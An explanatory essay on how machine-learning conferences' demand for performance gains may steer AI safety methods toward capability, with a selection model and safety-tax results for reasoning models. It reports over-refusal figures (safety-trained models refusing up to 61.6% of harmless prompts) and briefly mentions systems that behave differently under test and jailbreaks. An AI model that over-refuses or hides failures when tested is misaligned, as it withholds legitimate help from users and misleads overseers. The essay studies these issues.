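# How the demand for performance gains in machine-learning publishing shapes AI safety techniques

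## How machine-learning conferences came to ask for performance gains

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the best-known general ones are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Much research on AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm, appears at the same conferences. It includes work on making systems robust against deliberate attack, teaching them to avoid dangerous actions while they learn, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a system on a reward, a numerical score for good behaviour, learned from people's judgments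 of its outputs.

Reviewers at these conferences often expect a new method to score higher, learn faster or use fewer resources than earlier ones. This expectation, written or unwritten, is the performance-gain norm. The steering claim is that the norm affects which safety methods researchers develop, as well as which ones they can publish. If so, researchers may favor safety methods that also make AI systems more capable and leave undeveloped those that only make them safer.

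### How a conference accepts a paper

Authors submit a paper without their names on it; the NeurIPS (2026) handbook allows nine pages of main text. Several reviewers read the paper, score it and write reports. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees a group of reviewers, then recommends acceptance or rejection. For its 2026 conference, ICML planned on five or six papers per reviewer and drafted many reviewers from among the people submitting papers. It also required reviewers to have been a primary author of at least two peer-reviewed papers. Reviewers have therefore had their own work approved by earlier reviewers, which is one way for shared taste to persist.

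ICML and NeurIPS reject most submissions. ICML (2026) received 24,661 papers for its main track and accepted 6,552, about 27%. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, or 24.52%.

Acceptance matters because machine-learning careers depend on papers at these conferences, as careers in most other sciences depend on journal articles. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of how AI researchers came to evaluate their work, Koch and Peterson (2024) consider what follows when high-status publication depends on beating the best existing result. They argue that the safest career choice is therefore to start from the current best method and improve it slightly. Their evidence is 45 interviews, archives and counts of published papers. It does not include hiring or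 promotion records, so the career argument is plausible reasoning about incentives more than a measured effect.

### Benchmarks and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) breaks it into four parts, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as its example. The parts are a learning problem (name the digit in the image), a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric (the share of evaluation images the model gets right) and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. The split matters most, because a model that had merely memorised its training images would do badly on new ones.

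A baseline is the earlier method that a new one has to beat on the same benchmark. Every method has settings that its users must tune by trial and error, so the comparison is reliable only if researchers tune the baseline carefully too. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a case from language modelling in which a series of papers credited their gains to elaborate new network designs, when the gains came from tuning. After other researchers tuned all the designs with equal care, the best scores came from the long short-term memory network, a design that had hardly changed since 1997.

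### From a speech contest to the whole field

For its first three decades, AI had no such yardstick. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid for much of the work and attached few conditions. Koch and Peterson report that it gave leading groups at Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT grants of two to three million dollars a year. Its programme managers often lacked the technical knowledge to judge the results. According to one account of the 1980s, they gauged progress at meetings from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Rival schools disagreed about what intelligence was and demonstrated their ideas on toy problems, whose solutions rarely worked on larger ones. In the late 1980s, a commercial boom in rule-based "expert systems" collapsed, and AI lost much of its funding.

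Speech recognition had long been short of funds. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. So when Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, wanted to support it in 1985, he needed a way to show what the money achieved. He proposed a competition, formally called the Common Task Framework, in which teams would build systems to transcribe a recording they had not heard. The team whose system got the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

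Charles Wayne, another DARPA manager, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on hand-written rules. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that finds the most likely words for a stretch of sound. Linguists had dismissed the model as "dumb engineering", but it won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical system won by a wide margin.

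The contest let a funder without expertise see progress as a number, and it gave researchers a way to settle a dispute that years of argument had left open. DARPA did more to make this practice the norm than to invent it. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces benchmarks from the late 1950s through a dormant period in the 1970s to a revival in the late 1980s.

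During the 1990s and 2000s the method spread from speech to language processing, information retrieval and computer vision. David Aha, then a graduate student, had put a collection of datasets online, called the UCI repository. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, ranking algorithms on shared test data then became core practice. Conferences began to host contests without the involvement of a government agency, and companies began to sponsor them. The field's growth also helped the method spread. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered an earlier community in which everybody knew each other and funders supplied "patient money" with no deliverables. Some of them saw benchmarks as a way to track progress once the field was too large for everybody to know each other.

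Researchers did not yet judge methods by final accuracy alone. Many papers of the period included a learning curve, a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples, which let methods get credit for learning from little data. Tables of final accuracy later replaced most of these plots. Koch and Peterson write that, over the same years, beating the best previous score replaced theoretical novelty as the necessary, though not sufficient, condition for acceptance at the major venues. This is a historian's generalisation, which they do not test against reviewers' reports. Lipton and Steinhardt, writing as insiders in 2018, found that reviewers still highly valued technical novelty. Both accounts can be right if reviewers wanted a new method and a better score.

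In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million labelled photographs, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of about 10,000, and graphics processors made it practical to train a network that large. Neural networks had been unfashionable, and the demand for performance gains helped the outsiders who worked on them. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), doubts that the community would have accepted neural networks so soon without a striking result on a benchmark that everyone understood.

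Benchmarking later favoured deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, once it was established. Koch and Peterson tracked five approaches to AI through 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The number on the other approaches stayed level while the field grew quickly, so their share shrank. They attribute this partly to benchmarking and partly to the data, computing power and money that large companies brought in.

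According to the Max Planck essay, accuracy figures do not carry over from one image dataset to another, but models that rank higher on ImageNet tend to rank higher on other datasets too. Reviewers who asked for a better ImageNet score in those years were therefore asking for useful evidence.

### Three kinds of gain

"Performance gain" can mean three things, and the claim that demand for gains shapes safety techniques depends on distinguishing them. A method can raise the score on a task, reach the old score faster or with fewer resources, or improve a score meant to measure safety, such as the number of rule violations or the accuracy of a system under attack.

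The invented table below compares a baseline with five ways of training a chat assistant. Bold marks the numbers that each method's authors would put in their abstract.

| Method | Problems solved (%) | Training cost (processor-hours) | Unsafe answers per 100 harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70 | 100 | 12 |
| Worked examples | **76** | 100 | 9 |
| Faster training | 70 | **60** | 12 |
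| Refusal training | 70 | 100 | **4** |
| Self-checking | **76** | 100 | **4** |
| Strict filtering | 64 | 100 | **4** |

Each of the five beats the baseline somewhere, and a reviewer who wants to see a better number can find one in every row. Yet refusal training leaves the assistant exactly as able as before. Its gain is a safety-metric gain and nothing else. Worked examples and faster training bring capability gains, meaning improvements in what a system can do in general, whether or not it becomes safer. Faster training belongs here although its score is unchanged, because a developer who saves 40 processor-hours can spend them on a stronger model. (A higher score on one narrow test is a capability gain only if the improvement carries over to other tasks, which the table cannot show.)

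So the performance-gain norm does not logically require gains in capability, and a conference could satisfy it entirely with papers like the one on refusal training. There is some reason to expect, however, that reviewers might not accept a safety metric as readily as a task score. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that whether a photograph contains a bird does not depend on who is judging, while whether a system is safe depends on criteria that people have to agree on first. Decades of use have also given researchers confidence that task scores track real progress, and safety scores have no such record.

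Three more terms describe how safety and capability change together. A capability externality is a capability gain that is a side effect of safety research. Suppose the inventors of self-checking wanted only to stop unsafe answers, so they trained the assistant to review each reply before giving it. Reviewing replies also catches arithmetic mistakes, and the resulting six-point gain in the first column is the externality.

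The alignment tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by making a system safer. Strict filtering removes every text on dangerous subjects from the training data, along with some chemistry. The share of problems the assistant solves then falls from 70% to 64%, a tax of six percentage points. The tax is negative for self-checking, because it improves the assistant's performance as well as its safety.

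Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what general capability gains would have brought. The row for worked examples shows that an assistant that reaches 76% through ordinary training gives nine unsafe answers, compared with the baseline's twelve. Self-checking reduces the number to four. Three of the eight unsafe answers it removes would have gone with the added capability, so the other five are differential progress. Refusal training also removes eight, and all of them are differential progress because capability did not change. An author who presented the drop from twelve to nine as a safety advance would be safetywashing, that is, passing off a capability gain as progress in safety.

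### Three routes from a norm to a research field

Reviewers' expectations could reshape safety research by three routes: rejection, anticipation and accumulation. Each needs its own evidence.

The demand for performance gains affects safety techniques most directly when reviewers reject a safety paper because it lacks a gain they recognise. According to Lotfi and colleagues, reviewers under time pressure give too much weight to signals that are easy to check, such as benchmark scores, and when many of them take the same shortcut their errors stop cancelling out. Conferences do sometimes accept papers without such gains. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, did not claim to beat existing methods. One reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for NeurIPS, but the conference accepted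 it, and it became one of the most cited works in machine learning. This one celebrated paper doesn't show how reviewers treat ordinary ones. A rejected method can also still reach readers, since its authors can post the paper online or try another venue. If rejection were the only effect, the demand for gains would change what conferences publish and perhaps little else.

In the second route, researchers expect a rejection and choose another project. A doctoral student deciding between a tool for detecting failures and a training method that also raises the task score may pick the second as the "safest career choice" because it looks easier to publish. Lipton gives a small example of the same foresight from his own experience, though it concerned how to write a paper rather than which one to write. Early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations,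 not because the colleague approved but because that was how reviewing worked. This route is also the hardest to document because a project that nobody started, unlike a rejected manuscript, leaves no record. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that innovations never pursued cannot be observed.

Accumulation works more slowly, as later researchers build on what earlier ones published and cited. An established method comes with years of tuned settings, shared code and suitable hardware, and anyone with a different idea must rebuild much of that before the two can be compared. Lotfi and colleagues give machine translation as an example. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but systems based on phrase statistics performed better until the mid-2010s, when data, computing power and training methods had caught up. Neural systems then won on benchmarks, so the older approach's head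 start had delayed them but not shut them out. In safety research, an early preference for methods with capability gains could persist in the same way, with newcomers extending those methods because the code and baselines already exist, even after reviewers have stopped asking for the gains.

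## The view that the requirement steers safety research toward capability

The view that performance demands push safety research toward capability combines two arguments made separately. Lotfi and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows how to measure safety well, so a field that rewards measured progress may improve the wrong things. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety research can make AI systems more capable as a side effect, and that safety researchers should avoid this. The view needs both arguments because poor measurement alone would not explain why research would move toward capability in particular, and side effects alone would not show that conferences are responsible.

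### Benchmarks as a filter on ideas

Lotfi and colleagues take their central idea from exaptation, the biological term for the reuse of a trait for a purpose other than the one it evolved for. In early mammals, for example, bones that had helped to work the jaw became part of the middle ear. Technical ideas have similar histories. The U-Net, a neural network designed in 2015 to mark out regions in biomedical images, later became the core of systems that generate pictures. A field can't reuse an idea that has disappeared, so the ideas it will need later must first survive a period in which they look uncompetitive.

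The first premise is that benchmarks influence which ideas survive. Researchers know in advance which scores reviewers will compare and can choose projects accordingly. Lotfi and colleagues quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht, who wrote that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that researchers can approach by improving a score in many small steps. Benchmarks also affect who takes part, because groups with money for computing can raise the scores more easily. NeurIPS began as a meeting place for neuroscientists, cognitive scientists, physicists and computer scientists, but most of that coalition is now marginal at the big conferences.

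As evidence of narrowing, the paper cites Klinger and colleagues (2020), who analysed 110,000 AI papers and found that the diversity of themes had stagnated while research specialised in methods that need a lot of computing. The finding fits the premise but doesn't show that benchmarks are the cause. Lotfi and colleagues themselves list other contributors, including computing costs, the organisation of industry and ordinary agreement on methods that work.

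The second premise is that alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in keeping with human values, has no agreed ground truth to score against, and researchers work with several conflicting definitions of it. Researchers also disagree about how to define fairness, and Chouldechova proved in 2017 that some reasonable fairness criteria are incompatible. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that predicts reoffending generally cannot both mean the same thing for each group and make each kind of error equally often in both.

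Even when people agree on a criterion, they may struggle to measure whether a system meets it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, points out that most AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do. A score of 99.9% is a good result for most AI research, but in alignment research the remaining 0.1% is what matters, and a system that behaves differently under test could hide its failures altogether. Navaie also coded ten alignment papers in a pilot study. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. These figures are rough because the study had only one coder and ten papers, but they suggest that alignment researchers have kept ordinary reporting habits that suit their problem badly.

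The premise holds better for some safety problems than for others. It is a matter of fact whether a sticker on a stop sign makes a car's camera misread the sign, just as it is whether a photograph contains a bird. Lotfi and colleagues exempt practical constraints such as energy use and speed from their claim, and they could have exempted parts of robustness research too.

They conclude from the two premises that benchmarking a goal nobody has defined "accelerates progress toward whichever operationalization happens to gain traction first". An operationalization is a measurable stand-in for the goal. Current ones include the share of harmful requests a chatbot refuses, scores for social bias and the rewards used in RLHF. Once researchers have built tools and baselines around one of these, a better measure introduced later is at a disadvantage.

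Interviews with people who build safety benchmarks support part of this view. The participants in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) knew that changes in how people use AI could make their benchmarks less valid, yet only one updated his regularly. The others had not revised theirs since publication and had no plans to. They cited the cost and the lack of incentives, and one had given up on maintenance because he never heard whether anyone was using his benchmark. Old measures do stay in circulation unrevised, then, but his case shows that they may have few users and so steer little research.

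The conclusion so far concerns measurability, not capability. For example, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect refusal score but be useless. Researchers who optimized for that score would be improving a bad proxy while making their systems less capable.

### Ideas that nobody can observe

Lotfi and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument. If lost ideas leave no trace, no evidence could refute the claim that benchmarks cause the loss, and every example in the paper is of an idea that eventually succeeded. One example is backpropagation, the procedure for calculating how to adjust a neural network's parameters. Seppo Linnainmaa set out its mathematics in a 1970 Finnish master's thesis about rounding errors. Paul Werbos applied related techniques to neural networks in 1974 while trying to forecast politics, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method popular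 in 1986.

In reply, Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can name the missing ideas, but they draw a comparison with conservation biology. Biologists cannot say which extinct species would have proved essential, yet many people accept that preserving variety is sensible when nobody knows what the future will require. Unlike the lost ideas, the narrowing of research themes is observable. Lotfi and colleagues add that making room for unscored work, as they propose, would waste some effort if they are wrong, but that the field is discarding what it most needs if they are right.

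The comparison with extinction justifies some caution, but it doesn't show how large the loss is. Nobody has counted abandoned safety ideas the way conservation biologists count extinct species. Extinction is also permanent, whereas a written idea can be recovered later, as Linnainmaa's was, though it took others considerable work to recognise its use for neural networks. The evidence of narrowing covers AI research as a whole, so applying it to safety is an inference. The paper offers little to persuade a reader who thinks safety researchers already explore widely.

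### Why safety researchers might avoid capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk ("x-risk"), the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. They start from the claim that greater intelligence has mixed effects on safety, because a more capable system can avoid more accidents but can also do more damage if it acts destructively or someone directs it to. They compare this with the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, since a person can be knowledgeable and quick-witted without being honest or kind.

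Hendrycks and Mazeika's main illustration compares three models. Model B scores better than Model A, the starting point, on a safety metric but is no more capable, while Model C improves on A in both respects. A reviewer who values performance gains would probably prefer C, since it seems to offer B's safety gain and more capability as well. Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B. C's extra capability is a capability externality, and because capability can help or harm, nobody can be sure that C has made the world safer overall.

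Truthfulness is one of their examples. Making a system more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better calibrated (its confidence matches how often it is right) or more honest about what it believes. Accuracy is a capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also argue that because people prefer smarter assistants, training on human preferences over ordinary tasks tends to produce smarter assistants.

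Work on capability can also improve safety. Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large general dataset, was a way to raise accuracy, but it also made models more robust and easier to monitor. A rising safety score is therefore not always differential progress. For image classifiers, Hendrycks and Mazeika plot accuracy on ImageNet against performance at anomaly detection, the detection of inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate classifiers are generally better at it, but some methods improve detection without raising accuracy. Gains like Model B's are therefore possible, at least on this problem.

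They also argue that one more researcher adds little to capability work, which already has thousands, while many safety problems have hardly anyone working on them. They use this to answer the objection that some long-term safety problems require more capable systems to study. Safety researchers, they say, can work on problems that are open now and let the rest of the field build the stronger systems. That works only if the builders give safety researchers access. They also dispute the claim that a well-meaning group must stay ahead of careless rivals. They reply that the group could hardly count on keeping its lead and might do more good by spending the money on safety.

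Hendrycks and Mazeika still want researchers to limit how much safety features reduce performance, since developers are more likely to adopt features that reduce it little. They recommend reporting how much each method changes a safety metric and a correlate of general capability, and aiming for a large improvement in the first and almost no change in the second. Their appendix includes a checklist on which authors explain how their work might speed up general progress. In one completed example, researchers who built a test of moral behaviour in 25 text-adventure games admit that they sped up text generation in a widely used software library to run their experiments. They judged the contribution to capability minor because similar speedups already existed.

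The paper also names a field's incentives as a factor in safety, including whether people are rewarded for improving safety when capability does not advance. The performance-gain norm bears directly on that incentive. Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree with Lotfi and colleagues about measurement, however, because they regard a measurable benchmark as a sign that a safety problem is ready for progress. Ranking a conference's safety papers strictly by a safety metric would give Hendrycks and Mazeika much of what they want, but it would not address the problem of premature proxies. Welcoming exploratory work without scores would address that problem, but capability externalities could then go unmeasured.

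### A model of selection at a conference

An invented model shows how much difference it makes when reviewers count capability. Suppose that each safety method submitted to a venue has a safety gain *s* and a capability gain *c*. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They are independent, so a method's safety gain doesn't help predict its capability gain. The venue accepts the top quarter of submissions, which is close to the actual rates at ICML and NeurIPS.

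If the venue ranks on *s* alone, it accepts every method with a safety gain above 0.67. The accepted methods have an average safety gain of 1.27, which is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff (0.318) divided by the accepted share (0.25). Because this ranking ignores capability, the accepted methods average *c* = 0, and half of them reduce capability.

Now suppose the venue ranks methods on *s* + *c*. The sum has a standard deviation of √2, so its average among accepted methods is 1.27 × √2, or 1.80. The two gains contribute equally, so each averages 0.90. On average, accepted methods improve safety about 29% less than under ranking on *s* alone, and improve capability more.

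The share of accepted methods that lower capability falls from one half to one in eight. The quantities *s* + *c* and *s* − *c* are independent and have the same distribution, and *s* − *c* is the larger exactly when *c* is negative. An accepted method with negative *c* must therefore have both quantities above the cutoff, which happens with probability ¼ × ¼, and *s* − *c* must be the larger, which halves the probability to 1/32. Dividing by the acceptance rate of ¼ gives 1/8. In general, the share is half the acceptance rate, so if a venue accepted one paper in ten, one in twenty of its published methods would lower capability. By symmetry, when the venue accepts a quarter of papers, one in eight of the accepted methods makes safety worse, whereas none do when it ranks on *s* alone.

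The table adds a venue that gives capability a quarter of the weight of safety, and cases in which the two gains are correlated.

| Venue ranks on | Correlation of *s* and *c* | Average *s* accepted | Average *c* accepted | Accepted methods that lower capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0 | 1.27 | 0 | 50% |
| *s* + *c*/4 | 0 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 38% |
| *s* + *c* | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 12.5% |
| *s* | −0.5 | 1.27 | −0.64 | 76% |
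| *s* + *c* | −0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 24% |
| *s* | 0.5 | 1.27 | 0.64 | 24% |
| *s* + *c* | 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 4% |

The result depends most on the assumption that reviewers give a safety paper credit for capability gains. Without that credit, a demand for gains produces no tilt toward capability when *s* and *c* are independent. Even with the credit, the venue loses only 3% of the safety gain if reviewers weight capability a quarter as much as safety. It loses more under a strict veto than under equal weighting. If reviewers reject everything that lowers capability and then take the safest of the rest, both gains average 0.80.

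The model also assumes that the venue can measure *s* exactly, which Lotfi and colleagues doubt. Suppose instead that half the variance in the published safety score is random error. A venue that ranks on this score alone accepts methods with an average true safety gain of 0.90. That is the same loss in safety as from counting capability, but with no gain in *c*. Sensible reviewers would discount such an unreliable score. If they halve it and add an exactly measured capability gain, accepted methods average 0.52 on safety and 1.04 on capability. Reviewers who care equally about both would then select twice as much capability as safety, simply because they can measure capability better. The arguments about measurability and capability reinforce each other most strongly in this case.

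### Correlated gains and authors who adapt

Reviewers' preferences matter less when safety and capability gains tend to come together. With a correlation of 0.5, a venue that ignores capability still accepts methods that average 0.64 on it. Much of the externality would then exist whatever reviewers asked for, so it would be wrong to blame the conference for all of it. Demands for capability harm safety most when the correlation is negative, so that safer methods usually carry an alignment tax. In that case, counting capability halves the average safety gain from 1.27 to 0.64.

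*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) uses a similar correlation in its proposal for a fund to support safety work during a race to build artificial general intelligence. If the correlation is zero, the fund pays for pure differential progress. As the correlation rises, more of the money advances capability instead of safety. The fund would therefore support only projects whose measured correlation is below a limit. A conference could in principle apply the same test, but it would need a safety measure that it trusted.

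The table shows what a venue publishes from a fixed pool of methods. The steering claim is that the pool itself changes, which requires authors to respond to the venue's ranking. Suppose each author has some spare effort that can raise either *s* or *c*. If the venue ranks on *s*, the author puts all of it into safety. If the venue ranks on the sum, the author puts it into whichever score takes less effort per point. That may well be capability, which has long-established benchmarks and shared code. All the spare effort would then go into capability, even though reviewers value the two equally. Nobody has measured the relative effort required, and if safety points took less, the same rule would send the effort into safety.

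Imitation changes the pool more gradually, turning a one-time difference in acceptances into a lasting difference in what researchers develop. Suppose each year's new methods average halfway between the previous pool and the methods the venue accepted from it, with the same spread as before. If the venue ranks on *s*, the pool's average safety gain rises by 3.2 over five years and its average capability gain does not change. If it ranks on *s* + *c*, both rise by about 2.2.

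Reviewers may adapt as well. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models authors who choose between exploratory research and research aimed at acceptance, and reviewers who choose between careful reading and quick signals of merit. In its main example, acceptance is worth 1. Exploratory work subtracts 0.2 and has a 65% chance of acceptance with a careful reviewer, for a net payoff of 0.45. Work aimed at acceptance subtracts 0.1 and has a 45% chance, for a net payoff of 0.35. With a quick reviewer, the two chances are swapped. Authors do better by aiming at acceptance once more than a quarter of reviews are quick, so the shift can begin while most reviewers are still careful.

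When more papers are aimed at acceptance, reviewers have more work and more reason to review quickly, and the field can settle into either of two stable states. In the bad state, the venue accepts as many papers as in the good one, but their scientific value is 40% lower. Liu and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration, and they are concerned with AI-written papers that take little effort to produce, not with safety research. Their model still bears on the steering claim because it shows how a preference could outlast its original cause. No author gains by switching back while reviewers stay quick, and no reviewer gains by taking more care while the workload stays high. If submissions stop affecting how reviewers work, the trap disappears, and both of the starting populations that Liu and colleagues tested moved toward careful review in that version of the model.

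## The view that a performance gain is a fair thing to ask of a safety method

In the conference model above, reviewers who give credit for capability end up with less safety. Many people who work on safety would still give capability some credit. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, reports a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% of them disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities, and they had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than those colleagues were. The survey did not cover peer review. There are three separate arguments for letting reviewers ask for performance: developers will not adopt safety methods that make their products worse, nobody can judge a method without measuring it, and some safety properties are themselves capabilities.

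### Adoption under competition

A safety method protects people only if developers use it, and developers who compete for customers have a reason to drop one that lowers performance. *Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes two responses to this problem to the researcher Paul Christiano. Developers can accept the loss, out of conviction or because rivals agree to accept it together, or researchers can reduce it. Reviewers who favor safety methods with good task scores encourage researchers to reduce it.

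Jan Leike, who then led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay before release. *Linkpost Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes his rough guess that InstructGPT, an early model trained with human feedback, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that cost does not depend on model size. The delay had shrunk from about nine months to three because the team could reuse its code and data.

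Leike proposed measuring the performance an aligned model loses, or its "tax", by the extra computing power it needs to match its old score. If the model must write two answers to every question and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. In another example, the model writes four answers on a tenth of its tasks, and Leike put the tax at 40%. A reader pointed out that the remaining tasks still use as much computing power as before, so the total is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.3 times the old amount, and the tax is 30%. At that rate, a company that spends $10 million a month running its model would pay another $3 million, which it can easily weigh against the benefit.

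A company doesn't have to make that decision when a method has a negative tax. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* argues that companies optimise among the taxes and "windfalls" they know about, so a researcher who finds a new windfall can change companies' behaviour without asking them for a sacrifice. *The case for a negative alignment tax* goes further, arguing that a technique that improves both safety and capability is preferable to one that improves safety alone. Its main example is RLHF, which leading companies adopted because it made their products better.

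But a safety method that improves performance needs a conference's help least, because companies will adopt it for its performance whatever reviewers think. A method that prevents rare disasters but lowers a benchmark score by two points has no commercial backing, so it depends much more on publication. One reader of the essay added that alignment work can make AI more useful on average while a safe system remains harder to build than a dangerous one. Lost performance also matters less in some uses. Leike noted that a company could tolerate it in a system that does alignment research internally, since that system doesn't compete in a market.

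Adoption also requires only that the loss of performance be small. A developer who would accept a one-point loss for a large improvement in safety does not need a one-point gain. The argument therefore justifies only what Hendrycks and Mazeika already recommend, which is that researchers report how much their method reduces performance and keep the reduction small.

### What safety training costs reasoning models

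Large reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer. Developers often train a model to reason and then train it again to refuse harmful requests, and the safety training can damage the reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Safety Tax*, using s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using two datasets. DirectRefusal puts the same short thought before every refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning.

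After training on direct refusals, the model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of test questions, down from 60.4%. Its average score on three mathematics and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. The underlying model had scored 40.8% before it learned to reason at length, so the safety training more than cancelled the benefit of the reasoning training.

A different model lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training. SafeChain's text came from a related model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less harm when it resembles the model's own writing. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by having a model rephrase the safety examples before training on them. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had the model write the refusals from scratch. They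 told it that a request was harmful and that it should refuse, kept the answers that a separate safety classifier accepted, and trained the model on those answers without that instruction.

Another remedy is to restrict how much training can change. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can alter every entry. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a matrix *W* unchanged and adds a correction *BA*, the product of a tall, thin matrix and a short, wide one. At rank 1, *B* is a single column and *A* a single row, so for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, training adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of almost 16.8 million.

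Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that rank-1 LoRA was enough to make models with 7 to 14 billion parameters about as safe as full fine-tuning did, and the models still reasoned nearly as well as before. They argue that refusal is a simple behaviour and reasoning a complex one, so a small correction can add refusal without disturbing much else. The method did not work on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, and they did not test it against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

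Two other groups used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and learns from their scores instead of imitating fixed examples. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) reports gains in both safety and reasoning. The largest reasoning gain for its 7-billion-parameter model was 3.2 points on AIME24, a 30-problem mathematics competition, or about one more problem solved. This is good evidence that the training did not harm reasoning, but weak evidence that it helped.

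Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, also corrected each training step. Let *s* be the change to the parameters that most improves safety and *r* the change that most improves reasoning. If their inner product *s·r* is negative, the two conflict, and the method replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

With *s* = (−1, 2) and *r* = (1, 0), the inner product is −1 and the corrected change is (0, 2). The correction removes the part that would have hurt reasoning and keeps the rest of the safety change. This holds only approximately, for small steps. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1% on a mathematics test with the correction and 90.6% without it.

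The table compares models before and after safety training. Each group used its own tests, so the rows show changes within a study but can't be used to rank the methods.

| Study | Model | Safety training | Average reasoning or general score (%) | Safe answers to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | Direct refusals | 63.4 → 32.5 | 39.6 → 99.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4 → 56.3 | 39.6 → 69.2 |
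| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Direct refusals | 57.8 → 18.5 | 38.3 → 99.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B | Direct refusals, rephrased by the model | 57.8 → 48.7 | 38.3 → 96.3 |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | Refusals written by the model | 64.9 → 64.4 | 53.4 → 77.5 |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning | 54.5 → 55.9 | 26 → 66 |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reinforcement learning with corrected steps | 65.5 → 64.8 | 52.1 → 99.0 |

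The safety tax depends heavily on how the model is trained. Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on direct refusals, and its reasoning score fell by less than one point, compared with 31 points in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Lee and colleagues used LoRA throughout, which may explain much of the difference, although the models differed too. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which is hard to reconcile with the later results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, more cautiously recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming a loss.

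Reasoning scores can also miss some of the usefulness a model loses in safety training. Qwen3-1.7B kept its reasoning score after training on direct refusals, but it refused 61.6% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 1.2%. Sun and colleagues' method raised refusals on similar prompts from 4.7% to 47.7%, or to 22.3% when they added training against unnecessary refusals. Those prompts are deliberately confusing, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Sun and colleagues define the tax as the drop in performance on reasoning tasks, or zero if there is no drop, so unnecessary refusals do not count. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) uses a broader measure, the usefulness lost on harmless queries compared with the same model before safety training. By that measure, some of the methods that appear to have no tax in the table make the model noticeably less useful.

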